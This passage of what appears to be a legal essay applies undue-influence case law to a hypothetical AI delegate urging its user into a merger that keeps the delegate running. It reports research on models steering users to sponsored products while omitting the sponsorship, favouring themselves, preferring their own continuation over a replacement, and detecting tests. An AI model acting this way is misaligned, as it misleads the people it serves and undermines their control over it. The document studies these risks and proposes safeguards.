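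Rule-makers can also gather evidence about AI delegates that they can't get about human trustees. Nobody could ask Bierwirth to decide again with his job secure. But an independent tester could give the merger terms to a fresh instance of the delegate's model and ask it to advise as an outside evaluator. If that instance advised against the merger, Alice would have good reason to distrust her delegate's recommendation. If it also recommended the merger, she would learn less, because the supplier might have trained the same bias into both instances, and some reasoning models detect when they are being tested.

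This supports presuming a conflict whenever a merger would keep the recommending delegate running, while letting the supplier try to rebut that presumption with independent tests. It gives weaker support to the sole-interest rule's conclusive presumption, which *Keech v Sandford* justified partly as removing the reward for disloyalty. Taking away a gain can deter the supplier, but there is little evidence that the prospect of losing it would restrain the delegate. If the software itself is biased, a check before Alice agrees is likely to protect her better than a penalty afterwards.

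## Allcard v Skinner and Etridge: consent given on the advice of someone with influence

Alice's supplier would want a record that she agreed to the merger, because valid consent is a defence even under the sole-interest rule. If she agreed because her delegate urged her to, a court might ask whether the decision was really hers. English judges developed their approach to that question in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), about a woman who gave a fortune to a religious sisterhood. The House of Lords revised it in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), about wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' debts. In both cases the judges cared more about how the women came to agree than about whether they had made a good bargain.

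### Miss Allcard's gifts

In 1868, when Miss Allcard was 26, her wealthy father died and her priest introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood in London. She joined in 1870 and became a full member in 1871, taking vows of poverty and obedience. The vow of poverty required her to give up her property, though she could have given it to her relatives or to the poor. The rule of obedience required her to treat the voice of the Mother Superior, Miss Skinner, as the voice of God. Another rule forbade her to seek advice from outsiders without Miss Skinner's permission.

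Between 1871 and 1876, Miss Allcard gave Miss Skinner money and railway stock from her inheritance. The sisterhood spent the money on its charitable work and kept the stock. Miss Allcard said more than once that she wanted to leave, and Miss Skinner told her she had joined for life. Miss Allcard left in 1879, became a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 sued for £10,171. Allen (2022), in *Allcard v Skinner*, puts that sum at roughly £1.35 million in 2020 money.

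She lost at trial in January 1887. Mr Justice Kekewich considered six gifts of money worth £8,500 and found that she had made them intelligently. She had known the sisterhood's rules before she took her vows, and her brother, a barrister, had advised her before some of the early gifts. That week, The Spectator reported that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not legal advice.

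She appealed only over two transfers of railway stock in 1874, which account for the remaining £1,671. The Court of Appeal gave judgment on 9 July 1887, according to the heading of ICLR's official law report, *Allcard v. Skinner*. All three judges thought she could have recovered the stock if she had asked for it promptly, but two held that she had waited too long.

The appeal judges differed from Kekewich mainly about timing. He had concentrated on her state of mind when she chose to join, but Lord Justice Bowen thought a court should examine her position when she made each gift. By 1874 she could not freely consult anyone outside the sisterhood, and Miss Skinner controlled much of her contact with the outside world. What her brother had said years earlier did not make up for that.

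The same point would apply to Alice. Even if she chose her delegate carefully, after reading reviews and asking friends, she may not have agreed freely to a merger two years later, when the delegate was handling her bills and messages. A delegate that sorts her mail could also keep outside advice from her without any rule against seeking it, by ranking a consumer group's warning below a parking reminder.

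### Pressure and presumption

Lord Justice Cotton divided the cases into two classes, which lawyers now call actual and presumed undue influence. In the first, the giver proves that someone used improper means, such as fraud or coercion, to get the gift. In the second, she proves a relationship in which the recipient had influence over her, and the recipient then has to show that the giver acted freely.

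Miss Allcard's case was one of presumed influence. The judges found no evidence that anyone had pressed her to join or to give, and Miss Skinner had not kept the property for her own use. But Lord Justice Lindley called religious influence "the most dangerous and the most powerful" kind. Miss Skinner failed to rebut the presumption because she could not show that Miss Allcard had been free to take independent advice when she made the gifts.

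Lindley confined the presumption to gifts too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to explain. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls, whose speech all five judges supported, built the modern test on that passage. The person seeking to undo the transaction must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that the other person had gained ascendancy over her. She must also show that the transaction "calls for explanation". Lord Nicholls pointed out that if proof of trust were enough, courts would have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent and every agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fee. A transaction that disadvantages her more requires a stronger explanation.

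In a few relationships she does not have to prove the influence. These include parent and child, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, and *Allcard* added religious adviser and follower. The other side cannot dispute the influence in these relationships, but can still prove that she decided freely. Lord Nicholls left husband and wife off the list because spouses often give each other large benefits out of affection.

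A claimant alleging undue influence does not have to prove that the transaction was bad for her, though Lord Nicholls thought that harmless transactions would seldom lead to a dispute. Alice could therefore, in principle, have a merger set aside even if it had saved her money and the supplier could have defended it under Langbein's rule.

English judges have not settled whether undue influence is a form of wrongdoing. Cotton wrote that the court intervenes "on the ground of public policy", to prevent abuse of the relationship, and need not find any wrongful act. Sir Martin Nourse repeated this in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) to correct what he called "continuing misconceptions". But Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means that someone has misused influence.

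Allen describes an Australian case that comes close to Cotton's view. In *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna* (2002), a follower gave a Hare Krishna community her family home, worth $87,000, even though the recipients had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching. The judge found no exploitation but still found undue influence, mainly because the gift was so large and unwise.

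### Six years of delay

Soon after she left the sisterhood, Miss Allcard revoked her will, which had favoured it. She did not ask for the stock back until 1885, when she needed money. The Spectator reported that her first Catholic director had dissuaded her from reclaiming what she had given.

Lindley and Bowen held that this delay defeated her claim. From 1879 she was free of Miss Skinner's influence and could consult anyone she liked, so her silence counted as acceptance of the gifts. Lindley added that a person who suspects she may have rights but chooses not to find out what they are cannot later rely on her ignorance. Cotton dissented on this point and would have given her the stock.

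The judges thought that even if Allcard had claimed promptly, she could not have recovered money that the sisterhood had spent, while she was a member, on purposes she supported.

Miss Allcard's delay counted against her from the day she left the sisterhood. In a single-successor merger, Alice might never make a similar break, because the joint agent would continue to manage her affairs and advise her, perhaps even about whether the merger had been worthwhile. By analogy, a court should count her delay only from when she received advice from another source. But she could not recover what the joint agent had already used up. For example, if it had used her records to bargain with insurers last year, nobody could undo the use of that information in the finished negotiations.

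### Guarantees for a husband's debts

*Etridge* combined eight appeals. In seven, a bank sought possession of a family home that a wife had put up as security for the debts of her husband or his company. Each wife answered that she had signed because of her husband's undue influence. In the eighth, a wife sued the solicitor who had advised her.

In these cases, the husband had the influence, but the wife's contract was with the bank, which usually knew nothing about what he had said to her. A merger has the same structure, because the delegate advises Alice to agree, but her agreement is with Bob and the other members.

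Judges had struggled to decide whether a guarantee of this kind calls for explanation. The wife risks her home and receives nothing directly in return, but the family may live on the income from her husband's business. Lord Nicholls held that such a guarantee does not ordinarily call for explanation. A husband may be too hopeful about his prospects without misusing his influence. It is different if he explains the transaction inaccurately, or if his wife relies on him for the major financial decisions and he puts his own interests first.

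In *Hewett v First Plus Financial Group Plc* (2010), the Court of Appeal applied this to a husband who had hidden an affair from his wife. Without knowing about it, she agreed to a loan secured on their home, mainly to pay off his credit cards. The court held that she trusted him enough for him to owe her a duty, that the affair was material to her decision, and that he had abused her confidence, even though the decision was her own. Briggs, who later gave the leading judgment in *Rukhadze*, explained that she did not have to prove that she would have refused if she had known.

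Like the affair in that case, a delegate's stake is a reason to doubt whoever recommends the deal, even though it has no bearing on the price of insurance. If the delegate didn't tell Alice about its planned replacement, she could argue that its silence undermined her consent, even if the truth would not have changed her mind.

### When the bank has to act

The House of Lords held that a bank is "put on inquiry" whenever it knows that a wife is offering to guarantee her husband's debts. The Court of Appeal had required more, such as knowledge that the couple lived together or that she trusted him completely with money. Lord Nicholls thought that requirement would leave banks unsure whether they were on inquiry.

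He admitted that the phrase is misleading, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything. It has to take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the risk. If it fails to do so, and she proves undue influence, she can rely on her husband's conduct against the bank.

He then extended the rule to every guarantee where the guarantor's relationship with the debtor is not commercial. In an earlier case, Miss Burch, a junior employee who owned no shares in her employer's company, had guaranteed its overdraft without limit and given the bank a charge over her flat. But a joint loan to a husband and wife does not normally put the bank on inquiry, unless the bank knows that the money is really for the husband's purposes.

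### What the solicitor has to do

Banks did not want their own staff to explain guarantees to wives, because customers later accused branch managers of making promises. The banks asked for a letter from a solicitor instead. The wives' lawyers told the court that the solicitors' advice was often perfunctory, that the banks knew it, and that the whole system was "a charade". Lord Nicholls responded by setting out what the bank and the solicitor must do. The right-hand column of the table applies those steps to a merger by analogy.

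| Step in *Etridge* | Counterpart in a merger |
|---|---|
| The bank writes to the wife directly, explains that advice will make it hard for her to dispute the guarantee later, and asks her to name a solicitor | The other members, or whoever admits new members for them, contact Alice without going through her delegate |
| The bank sends the solicitor details of the husband's debts and the new loan, and reports any suspicion that he has misled her | They send her adviser the weights, the other members' liabilities and an account of what each delegate and supplier would gain |
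| The solicitor meets the wife face to face, without her husband | The adviser talks to Alice through a channel that her delegate cannot read or edit |
| The solicitor explains in plain language what she could lose, including her home | The adviser explains what she could lose, including the power to dismiss her delegate and the control of her records |
| The solicitor makes clear that the choice is hers and asks whether she would like to negotiate | The adviser asks whether she wants to refuse, or to hold out for a right to leave |
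| The bank waits for the solicitor's written confirmation | The members wait for the adviser's confirmation before her delegate transfers anything |

The solicitor does not have to approve of the deal. Lord Nicholls quoted a 1911 judgment that distinguished independent advice from "independent and competent approval". A wife may make a financially unwise decision for her own reasons, and the solicitor should refuse to act only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

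Lord Nicholls also allowed the wife's solicitor to act for the husband in the same transaction, provided that no conflict arises. He reasoned that a separate solicitor would cost more and that some wives would rather talk to one they know. He thought the wife had enough assurance because the solicitor owes professional duties to her alone when advising her. Alice would not have that assurance if her adviser were a second agent from her own supplier, because the agent would have no career to lose if it advised her badly.

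Lord Nicholls accepted that even good advice may not free someone from another person's influence, because she can understand a transaction perfectly and still be acting under it. He also held that the bank can normally rely on the solicitor's confirmation. If the advice was poor, the wife has to sue the solicitor, unless the bank knew or should have realised that something was wrong. Mrs Etridge lost her appeal, but Mrs Wallace won the right to a trial because the solicitor in her case had not been acting for her.

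The procedure therefore protects banks more dependably than wives. Lord Nicholls called it a compromise and said only a ban on such guarantees would remove the risk. But he thought couples must be free to borrow against their homes, which are usually their most valuable asset and a significant source of capital for small businesses. His reasoning resembles Langbein's argument against the sole-interest rule, but Langbein would examine the transaction after a beneficiary had complained, while *Etridge* requires the bank to act before the wife signs.

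### An adviser who did not know enough

*Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* shows how honest advice can fail. Inche Noriah was a very old Malay woman who could not read. According to *Fiduciary Relationships*, a law firm's account of the case, her nephew managed all her affairs. On 18 April 1922 she signed a deed giving him land in Singapore. She later asked a court to set the deed aside. Supreme Today's *Inche Noriah binte Mohamed Tahir Versus Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1928) records that the trial judge agreed with her, but a majority of the appeal court held that there was no presumption of undue influence and that, if there had been one, the nephew had rebutted it.

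The Privy Council, which heard final appeals from British colonies, set the gift aside in 1928. A solicitor had explained the deed to her in good faith and had satisfied himself that she understood it and was signing freely. But he did not find out that the land was almost everything she owned, and he did not tell her that she could instead leave it to her nephew in a will, which would have let her change her mind at any time before she died.

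Lord Hailsham, who gave the judgment, said that to rebut the presumption the recipient must prove that the giver exercised a free and independent will, and may use any evidence to do so. Independent advice is the most obvious proof, and sometimes the only proof available.

The Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Niersmans v Pesticcio* (2004), where a man of well below average intelligence had given his house to his sister. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* notes that a solicitor had met him several times at the sister's request. The gift still failed because the advice had to be "relevant and effective" in freeing him from her influence, and the meetings alone did not prove that it was.

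An adviser who read only the merger terms would be in the same position as Inche Noriah's solicitor. To judge how much Alice was giving up, the adviser would need to know how much of her life the delegate runs. For someone whose delegate pays every bill and holds every password, a merger may involve practically everything they have, as the gift of land did for Inche Noriah.

The adviser should also tell Alice about the closest thing she has to a will, a coalition that she can leave at the next renewal date. It might get her most of the insurance discount, and she could still change her mind. Her delegate may have little reason to mention this option if it would be replaced under a coalition too. Much of what the adviser needs is in the delegate's own files, so the adviser should work from the original records, not the delegate's summary.

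Alice is unlikely to pay a lawyer $500 to advise on a merger that saves her $200 a year. An AI adviser from an unconnected company might do the work for very little. Lord Hailsham's test does not rule that out, because he left open how the recipient proves that the decision was free. The members would still need evidence that the adviser was competent, had the facts and had no interest in the outcome.

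### The American rules

The American Law Institute has summarised the corresponding American law in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981) and the Restatement (Third) of Property (2003). The table sets out the most relevant sections.

| Section | Transactions it covers | Ground for undoing them | What can save them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, section 177 | Any contract, including one where the influence came from an outsider | Unfair persuasion by someone who dominates a person, or whom the relationship justifies her in trusting not to act against her welfare | If an outsider had the influence, the other party gave value or materially relied on the contract, in good faith and without reason to know |
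| Contracts, section 173 | A contract between a fiduciary and a beneficiary about matters within their relationship | The relationship itself | Fair terms, together with assent based on full understanding of the beneficiary's rights and the relevant facts |
| Property, section 8.3 | Gifts and wills | Influence that overcame the giver's free will and produced a gift that the giver would not otherwise have made | Evidence that the giver acted freely |

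Section 177 fits Alice's case best. Bob gives value when he pools his own records and custom, so Alice could undo her agreement with him only if he acted in bad faith or had reason to know about the undue influence. The section has no list of steps like Lord Nicholls's. Under its official comment, a court considers whether the persuasion seriously impaired the person's judgment, taking into account how unfair the bargain was, whether independent advice was available, and how susceptible the person was to persuasion.

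Section 173 would apply if the supplier ran the joint agent and contracted with Alice directly, and a court treated the supplier as her fiduciary. It is stricter than Langbein's rule because it requires both good terms and Alice's agreement with full knowledge.

Section 8.3 covers gifts, so it would matter mainly if Alice contributed a great deal to the merger and got little in return. A court presumes undue influence when there is a confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances, such as haste, secrecy, a lack of independent advice, or the influencer's own part in arranging the gift. A delegate that negotiated the merger, wrote the only summary of it and told Alice to accept by Friday would create several of these circumstances. But the section requires proof that the influence changed the outcome, which the wife in *Hewett* did not have to show.

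### Whether daily reliance is enough

English courts do not normally treat a bank as having influence over its customer, even though people rely on banks every week for most of their adult lives. Most customers use a bank to carry out decisions they have already made. Lord Nicholls looked for trust in the management of a person's financial affairs, or for dependence or vulnerability. How often Alice uses her delegate therefore matters less than which decisions she leaves to it.

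The delegate's logs could help show this. If Alice reads its suggestions, compares them with other offers and rejects one in three, her daily use proves little. But if she has approved each of the last 200 within seconds, she has in practice stopped deciding. Judges in the human cases rarely had such direct evidence.

Marks would also consider how the supplier marketed the delegate. He places AI systems on a spectrum, from those that companies market for roles fiduciaries have traditionally filled to those that users treat as authorities even though they were never presented that way. A delegate advertised as looking after your affairs is near the first end, and a general chatbot that Alice happens to ask about insurance every day is near the second.

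Affection might also be a source of influence. Clare Huntington, a professor of family law, argues in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* that AI companionship is "a new kind of relationship" and that regulation should start from that fact, though she does not propose treating chatbots like spouses. She thinks people experience these relationships as real. If they do, a delegate that chats with Alice every evening could have more influence over her than it would from its work on her bills alone.

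Reliance would still not be enough without a transaction that calls for explanation. Saving $200 is an obvious ordinary motive for joining a buying group for a year, but not for permanently giving up the power to dismiss the agent that runs her affairs. So daily reliance alone should not raise the presumption, but standing authority over her finances combined with a single-successor merger that she cannot leave probably should.

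### Whether software can exert undue influence

Undue influence is difficult to apply to AI, according to Paterson and Bant (2026) in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, because courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. Neighbouring areas of law have the same difficulty. English rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency (Young, 2026, *When chatbots mislead*), and in January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce opened a consultation on who is liable for harm that AI causes.

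One solution is to treat the supplier as the influencer and the delegate as its instrument. This fits Marks's view that the deployer owes the duties, and it works well when the supplier gains from the merger. It is less convincing when the supplier was planning to retire the delegate and gained nothing, because the supplier then never preferred its own interests to Alice's.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's state of mind. Courts infer it from conduct, impute it from one person to another and sometimes invent it, because it helps them allocate responsibility. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay separate whether an AI is a legal person from how the law assigns intent, so that "the AI is the means of attribution, not its target." On this view, a court could treat the delegate's slanted advice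 as intentional and hold a person or company responsible for it.

Alice may not need to go that far. If Cotton was right that the court intervenes on grounds of public policy, without finding a wrongful act, presumed undue influence does not depend on anybody's intention. Miss Skinner lost the argument about influence although nobody had shown that she did anything wrong. The outcome on that issue depended on Miss Allcard's position when she made the gifts, and software can put a person in that position. Lord Nicholls's wording is harder to satisfy because it requires someone to have misused influence. But a court could find misuse in advice that favoured the adviser's survival over the user's interests, without deciding whether the software wanted to survive.

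Cotton's reasoning suits the problem better. The rule is meant to ensure that a decision belongs to the person it binds, and it would be odd to protect Alice from a trusted nephew but not from a trusted program that gave the same advice. Courts could take this reasoning too far by treating all effective persuasion as undue, particularly since AI systems can be persuasive in ordinary conversation. The requirement that the transaction call for explanation guards against that.

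Alice would ask the court to undo her agreement with the other members, who are people or companies, so she would not have to sue her delegate. Similarly, in most of the *Etridge* cases the dispute was between the wife and the bank, and the husband did not have to be a defendant.

Compensation requires someone who is liable to pay it. Wills's *Care for Chatbots* examines whom a user could sue for negligence in Canada and England after relying on a language model. An early difficulty is identifying who is making a statement when the model generates it. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* reports significant gaps in British law in all four situations it considers, including one where an AI companion gradually shifts a user's political beliefs. For now, Alice would be more likely to get out of the merger than to get damages.

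### What the other members would have to do

Bob and the other members might not be put on inquiry. Lord Nicholls set his low threshold for guarantees, which appear one-sided. Everyone is meant to gain from a merger, so it looks more like a joint loan to a husband and wife. The members could also argue that Alice's relationship with her delegate is commercial because she pays for it.

Neither argument is very strong. A bank cannot rely on the joint-loan exception if it knows the money is really for the husband. The members would know, or could easily find out, that the agent advising Alice would keep running because of her consent. That is a more specific warning than the mere fact of a marriage. Lord Nicholls excluded commercial relationships because people in business can look after themselves. That is hardly true of someone who delegates her affairs because she cannot manage them all.

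Bob may know none of this, since his delegate negotiated for him. Agency law ordinarily treats what an agent knows as known to the principal, so Bob could be on inquiry about Alice without ever having heard of her. That seems hard on Bob, who may be under his delegate's influence too and could do little about the problem alone. If each of a thousand households had to check that the other 999 had taken proper advice, there would be 999,000 checks, whereas a single admission procedure run by somebody with no stake in the merger would need a thousand.

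The members would have good reason to pay for one. If the same defect affected everyone's consent, any of them might be able to leave, and the joint agent could lose the bargaining power that justified the merger. The threat of having a deal undone made British banks change how they dealt with wives. It may have no effect on a delegate, but it could have a similar effect on the people and companies who want the merger to last.

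## Experiments on interested and persuasive AI advice

A court deciding whether Alice's consent binds her would want to know whether her delegate's advice was slanted and how strongly it influenced her. Researchers have studied both questions with AI systems, mostly in 2025 and 2026, though never in a merger. They have also tested common safeguards, including disclosure and second opinions.

### Advice that earns the company a commission

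Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel company. The company's instructions encouraged the model to favour airlines that paid a commission, but did not order it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to recommend either a sponsored one or an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time.

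| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

In another test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and only wanted to book it. Most models usually brought up the sponsored alternative. When they did, they omitted the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's features, so a rule that only forbade lying would not have prohibited any of this conduct.

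They also varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000, and fitted the recommendations to a formula:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission in dollars.

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β measures how much the cost to the user reduces that tendency, and γ measures how much the company's gain increases it. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. Some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a larger commission could hardly raise the rate. Even so, a small stake is poor evidence that an AI system's advice is fair, because a model may follow its company's hint whatever the amount, whereas a human trustee may not bother to cheat for $10.

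When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. Alice's supplier therefore could not prove that her delegate was loyal by showing that it had been told to be.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. The figures are sensitive to small technical choices. The first attempt produced a rate of 4.7% because the model used to classify the answers reached its token limit before it gave a classification.

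Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders, then had a user describe financial distress. The open-weight models promoted the loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts come from a keyword search, so a reply that warned against payday loans could count as promotion. Maier and colleagues put this error below 2% after reading 30 replies, but 30 is too few to establish that. The true promotion rate is probably still very high.

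A company had asked for the bias in all these tests, so they provide good evidence about conflicts that come from the supplier but little about a delegate with a stake of its own.

### Advice that favours the model

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether models show favouritism without being asked to. They told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash either their true identity or that they were a rival model. Each model then rated a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, or a product built on one of them. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated security software 5.74 out of 7 on average if GPT powered it and 5.62 if Gemini did. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered software 5.60 and the Gemini-powered software 5.88.

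The models favoured whatever matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons. Lehr and colleagues calculated that the matching option would score higher 65.6% of the time. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased reduced this only to 64.9%. The differences in score were small, often less than a quarter of a point, so they would mainly affect close decisions, which may well include a merger that saves $200 a year but is hard to leave.

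*Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports a contrary result. Researchers swapped the model names on plans for defending computer networks, so that ChatGPT's plan carried Claude's name, for example. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok then scored the plans. Across 108 comparisons, seeing its own name on a plan did not, on average, change the score a model gave.

One possible explanation is that models cannot always identify themselves. GPT-4o, accessed through the developer interface, showed no preference for itself until Lehr and colleagues told it its name. A personal delegate would normally be able to identify itself and its supplier, so the experiments that assign a model an identity are the better guide to Alice's case.

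A greater risk to the user does not reliably remove the bias. Migliarini and colleagues had models judge an upgrade both as the installed system and as its proposed replacement. In a version where the installed system was a known security risk, one Qwen model still favoured itself in 78.4% of scenarios, about the same as without that risk. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 54.7% to 36.8%.

A delegate might also favour a merger without having any stake in it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models often recommended AI when people asked where to invest or what to study. Changing only a job's title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. A delegate with this tendency could overrate a joint AI agent and underrate a human insurance broker. Rules about conflicts of interest would not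 correct that, because the delegate would gain nothing from the mistake.

### How far conversation changes opinions

The largest persuasion study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

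The average version of the AI moved opinions 9.4 points more than a control condition did. One month later, participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. If the same fraction of a 9.4-point shift persisted, between 3 and 4 points would remain.

Models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, some of it wrong. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When one model was told to make things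 up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, which is only mildly reassuring because the models in the study had just a few facts about each participant. A delegate might have years of Alice's messages and could know which argument had worked on her before.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in 18,978 conversations. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 51 words at human speed, its effect fell by about 4 points, from roughly 14, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting the length of a delegate's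 case for merging would therefore reduce the delegate's influence, though the shorter case might leave out something Alice needed to know.

### Choices with money at stake

People can change a political opinion in a survey without consequence, and such a change is a poor guide to what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a conversation with AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. People who felt they had learned something tended to change their attitudes, but that feeling had little to do with whether they signed. The 9.4 points that models gained on political issues therefore don't show how likely Alice would be to accept a merger.

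There is less evidence on how well AI persuades people to give money, but the measured effects are large. In the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Alice's position. In it, 2,012 American ebook readers each chose a book that they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

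| How the participant chose a book | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI told to promote them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to promote them secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

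Picking at random would have given 20%. The second row shows that talking to an AI made little difference by itself; the large effect came from telling it to persuade.

The models rarely invented facts. The sponsored books did best in conversations where the model attached caveats to the other books or described them in a perfunctory way. Salvi and colleagues did not control which techniques the models used, so this is only a correlation. But the pattern resembles the worry in *Keech v Sandford* about a trustee who does not try hard. A delegate could describe an independent buying group accurately in one dull sentence and then spend a page on the merger.

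Participants could exchange their book for $1, both before and after learning about the sponsorship. In the groups where the AI had promoted books, about 5 percentage points fewer kept the book once they knew. Most who chose to keep it the first time did so again. Similarly, Alice might be content with a merger she would not have chosen on fair advice, so her satisfaction a year later would not prove the advice was sound.

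The books cost $7.40 on average, and the task took about 11 minutes. None of these trials followed people who had relied on one delegate for months, and none asked anyone to give up a legal right or anything like Alice's power to dismiss her delegate. People presumably think harder about such a large decision, but a merger is also much harder to judge than a novel. Long experience might make Alice more trusting or more sceptical. The rates in the table therefore can't be applied to a merger, although they make it unsafe to assume she would notice slanted advice.

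### Telling people about the conflict

Most proposed loyalty laws for AI agents rely partly on disclosure. The best-known evidence against relying on it comes from an experiment with human advisers that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Clients estimated how much money was in jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jars closely and sent each client a suggested figure. Clients earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their client's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

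| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average client estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Clients were more suspicious when the conflict was disclosed. Their estimates averaged $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 when they did not know about the conflict. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4.00, so the clients' estimates ended up $1.33 higher and they did worse. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount what they hear and because they feel that a warning has given them permission.

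Later experiments with human advisers had mixed results. Cain and colleagues found the same pattern in 2011, but Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in 2013 that disclosure neither helped nor hurt. Sunita Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure can make advice less biased when advisers work under a strong norm of putting clients first.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) also found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased if somebody other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or if people could decide in private or change their minds later. For a merger, this suggests that Alice should learn of her delegate's stake through the members' admission procedure and have time to withdraw.

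For AI advisers, the evidence is in the fourth row of the book experiment. Of the participants given the warning and labels, 55.5% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart, which weakens the comparison. The labels may have helped a little, but most participants who had them still picked a sponsored book.

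In 2005, human advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. The AI advisers used almost the same techniques to almost the same extent with the labels as without them, although they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. So the idea that disclosure gives the adviser permission to exaggerate may not apply to software. But people still failed to discount the advice enough, as clients of human advisers had, so this problem does seem to extend to AI advice.

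Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to choose. If Alice's only other choice is a newer system from the same supplier, she could fully understand her delegate's stake and still have little she could do about it.

### Asking for a comparison first

Maier and colleagues found that a simpler remedy worked much better. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, in a request of only about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models.

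Alice could ask for the same kind of table, with rows for the merger, an independent buying group and the newer system, and columns for price, control of her records and her right to leave. But the model in the flight experiment had exactly two options, which differed mainly in price. A table can correct a slanted description of the options Alice's delegate found, but it would still omit a buying group the delegate never looked for.

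Letting the model reason for longer is less dependable. Migliarini and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's self-preservation rate fell from 69.8% to 37.9% with more reasoning. But in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by 17.5 percentage points for users who seemed well off.

### A second opinion from another AI

An AI from an unconnected company could meet the legal standard for independent advice and still make the same mistakes as Alice's delegate.

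*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together exactly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The true gap between models and humans may be smaller, because the human range comes from other research and because some correlation is unavoidable when an event surprises everyone.

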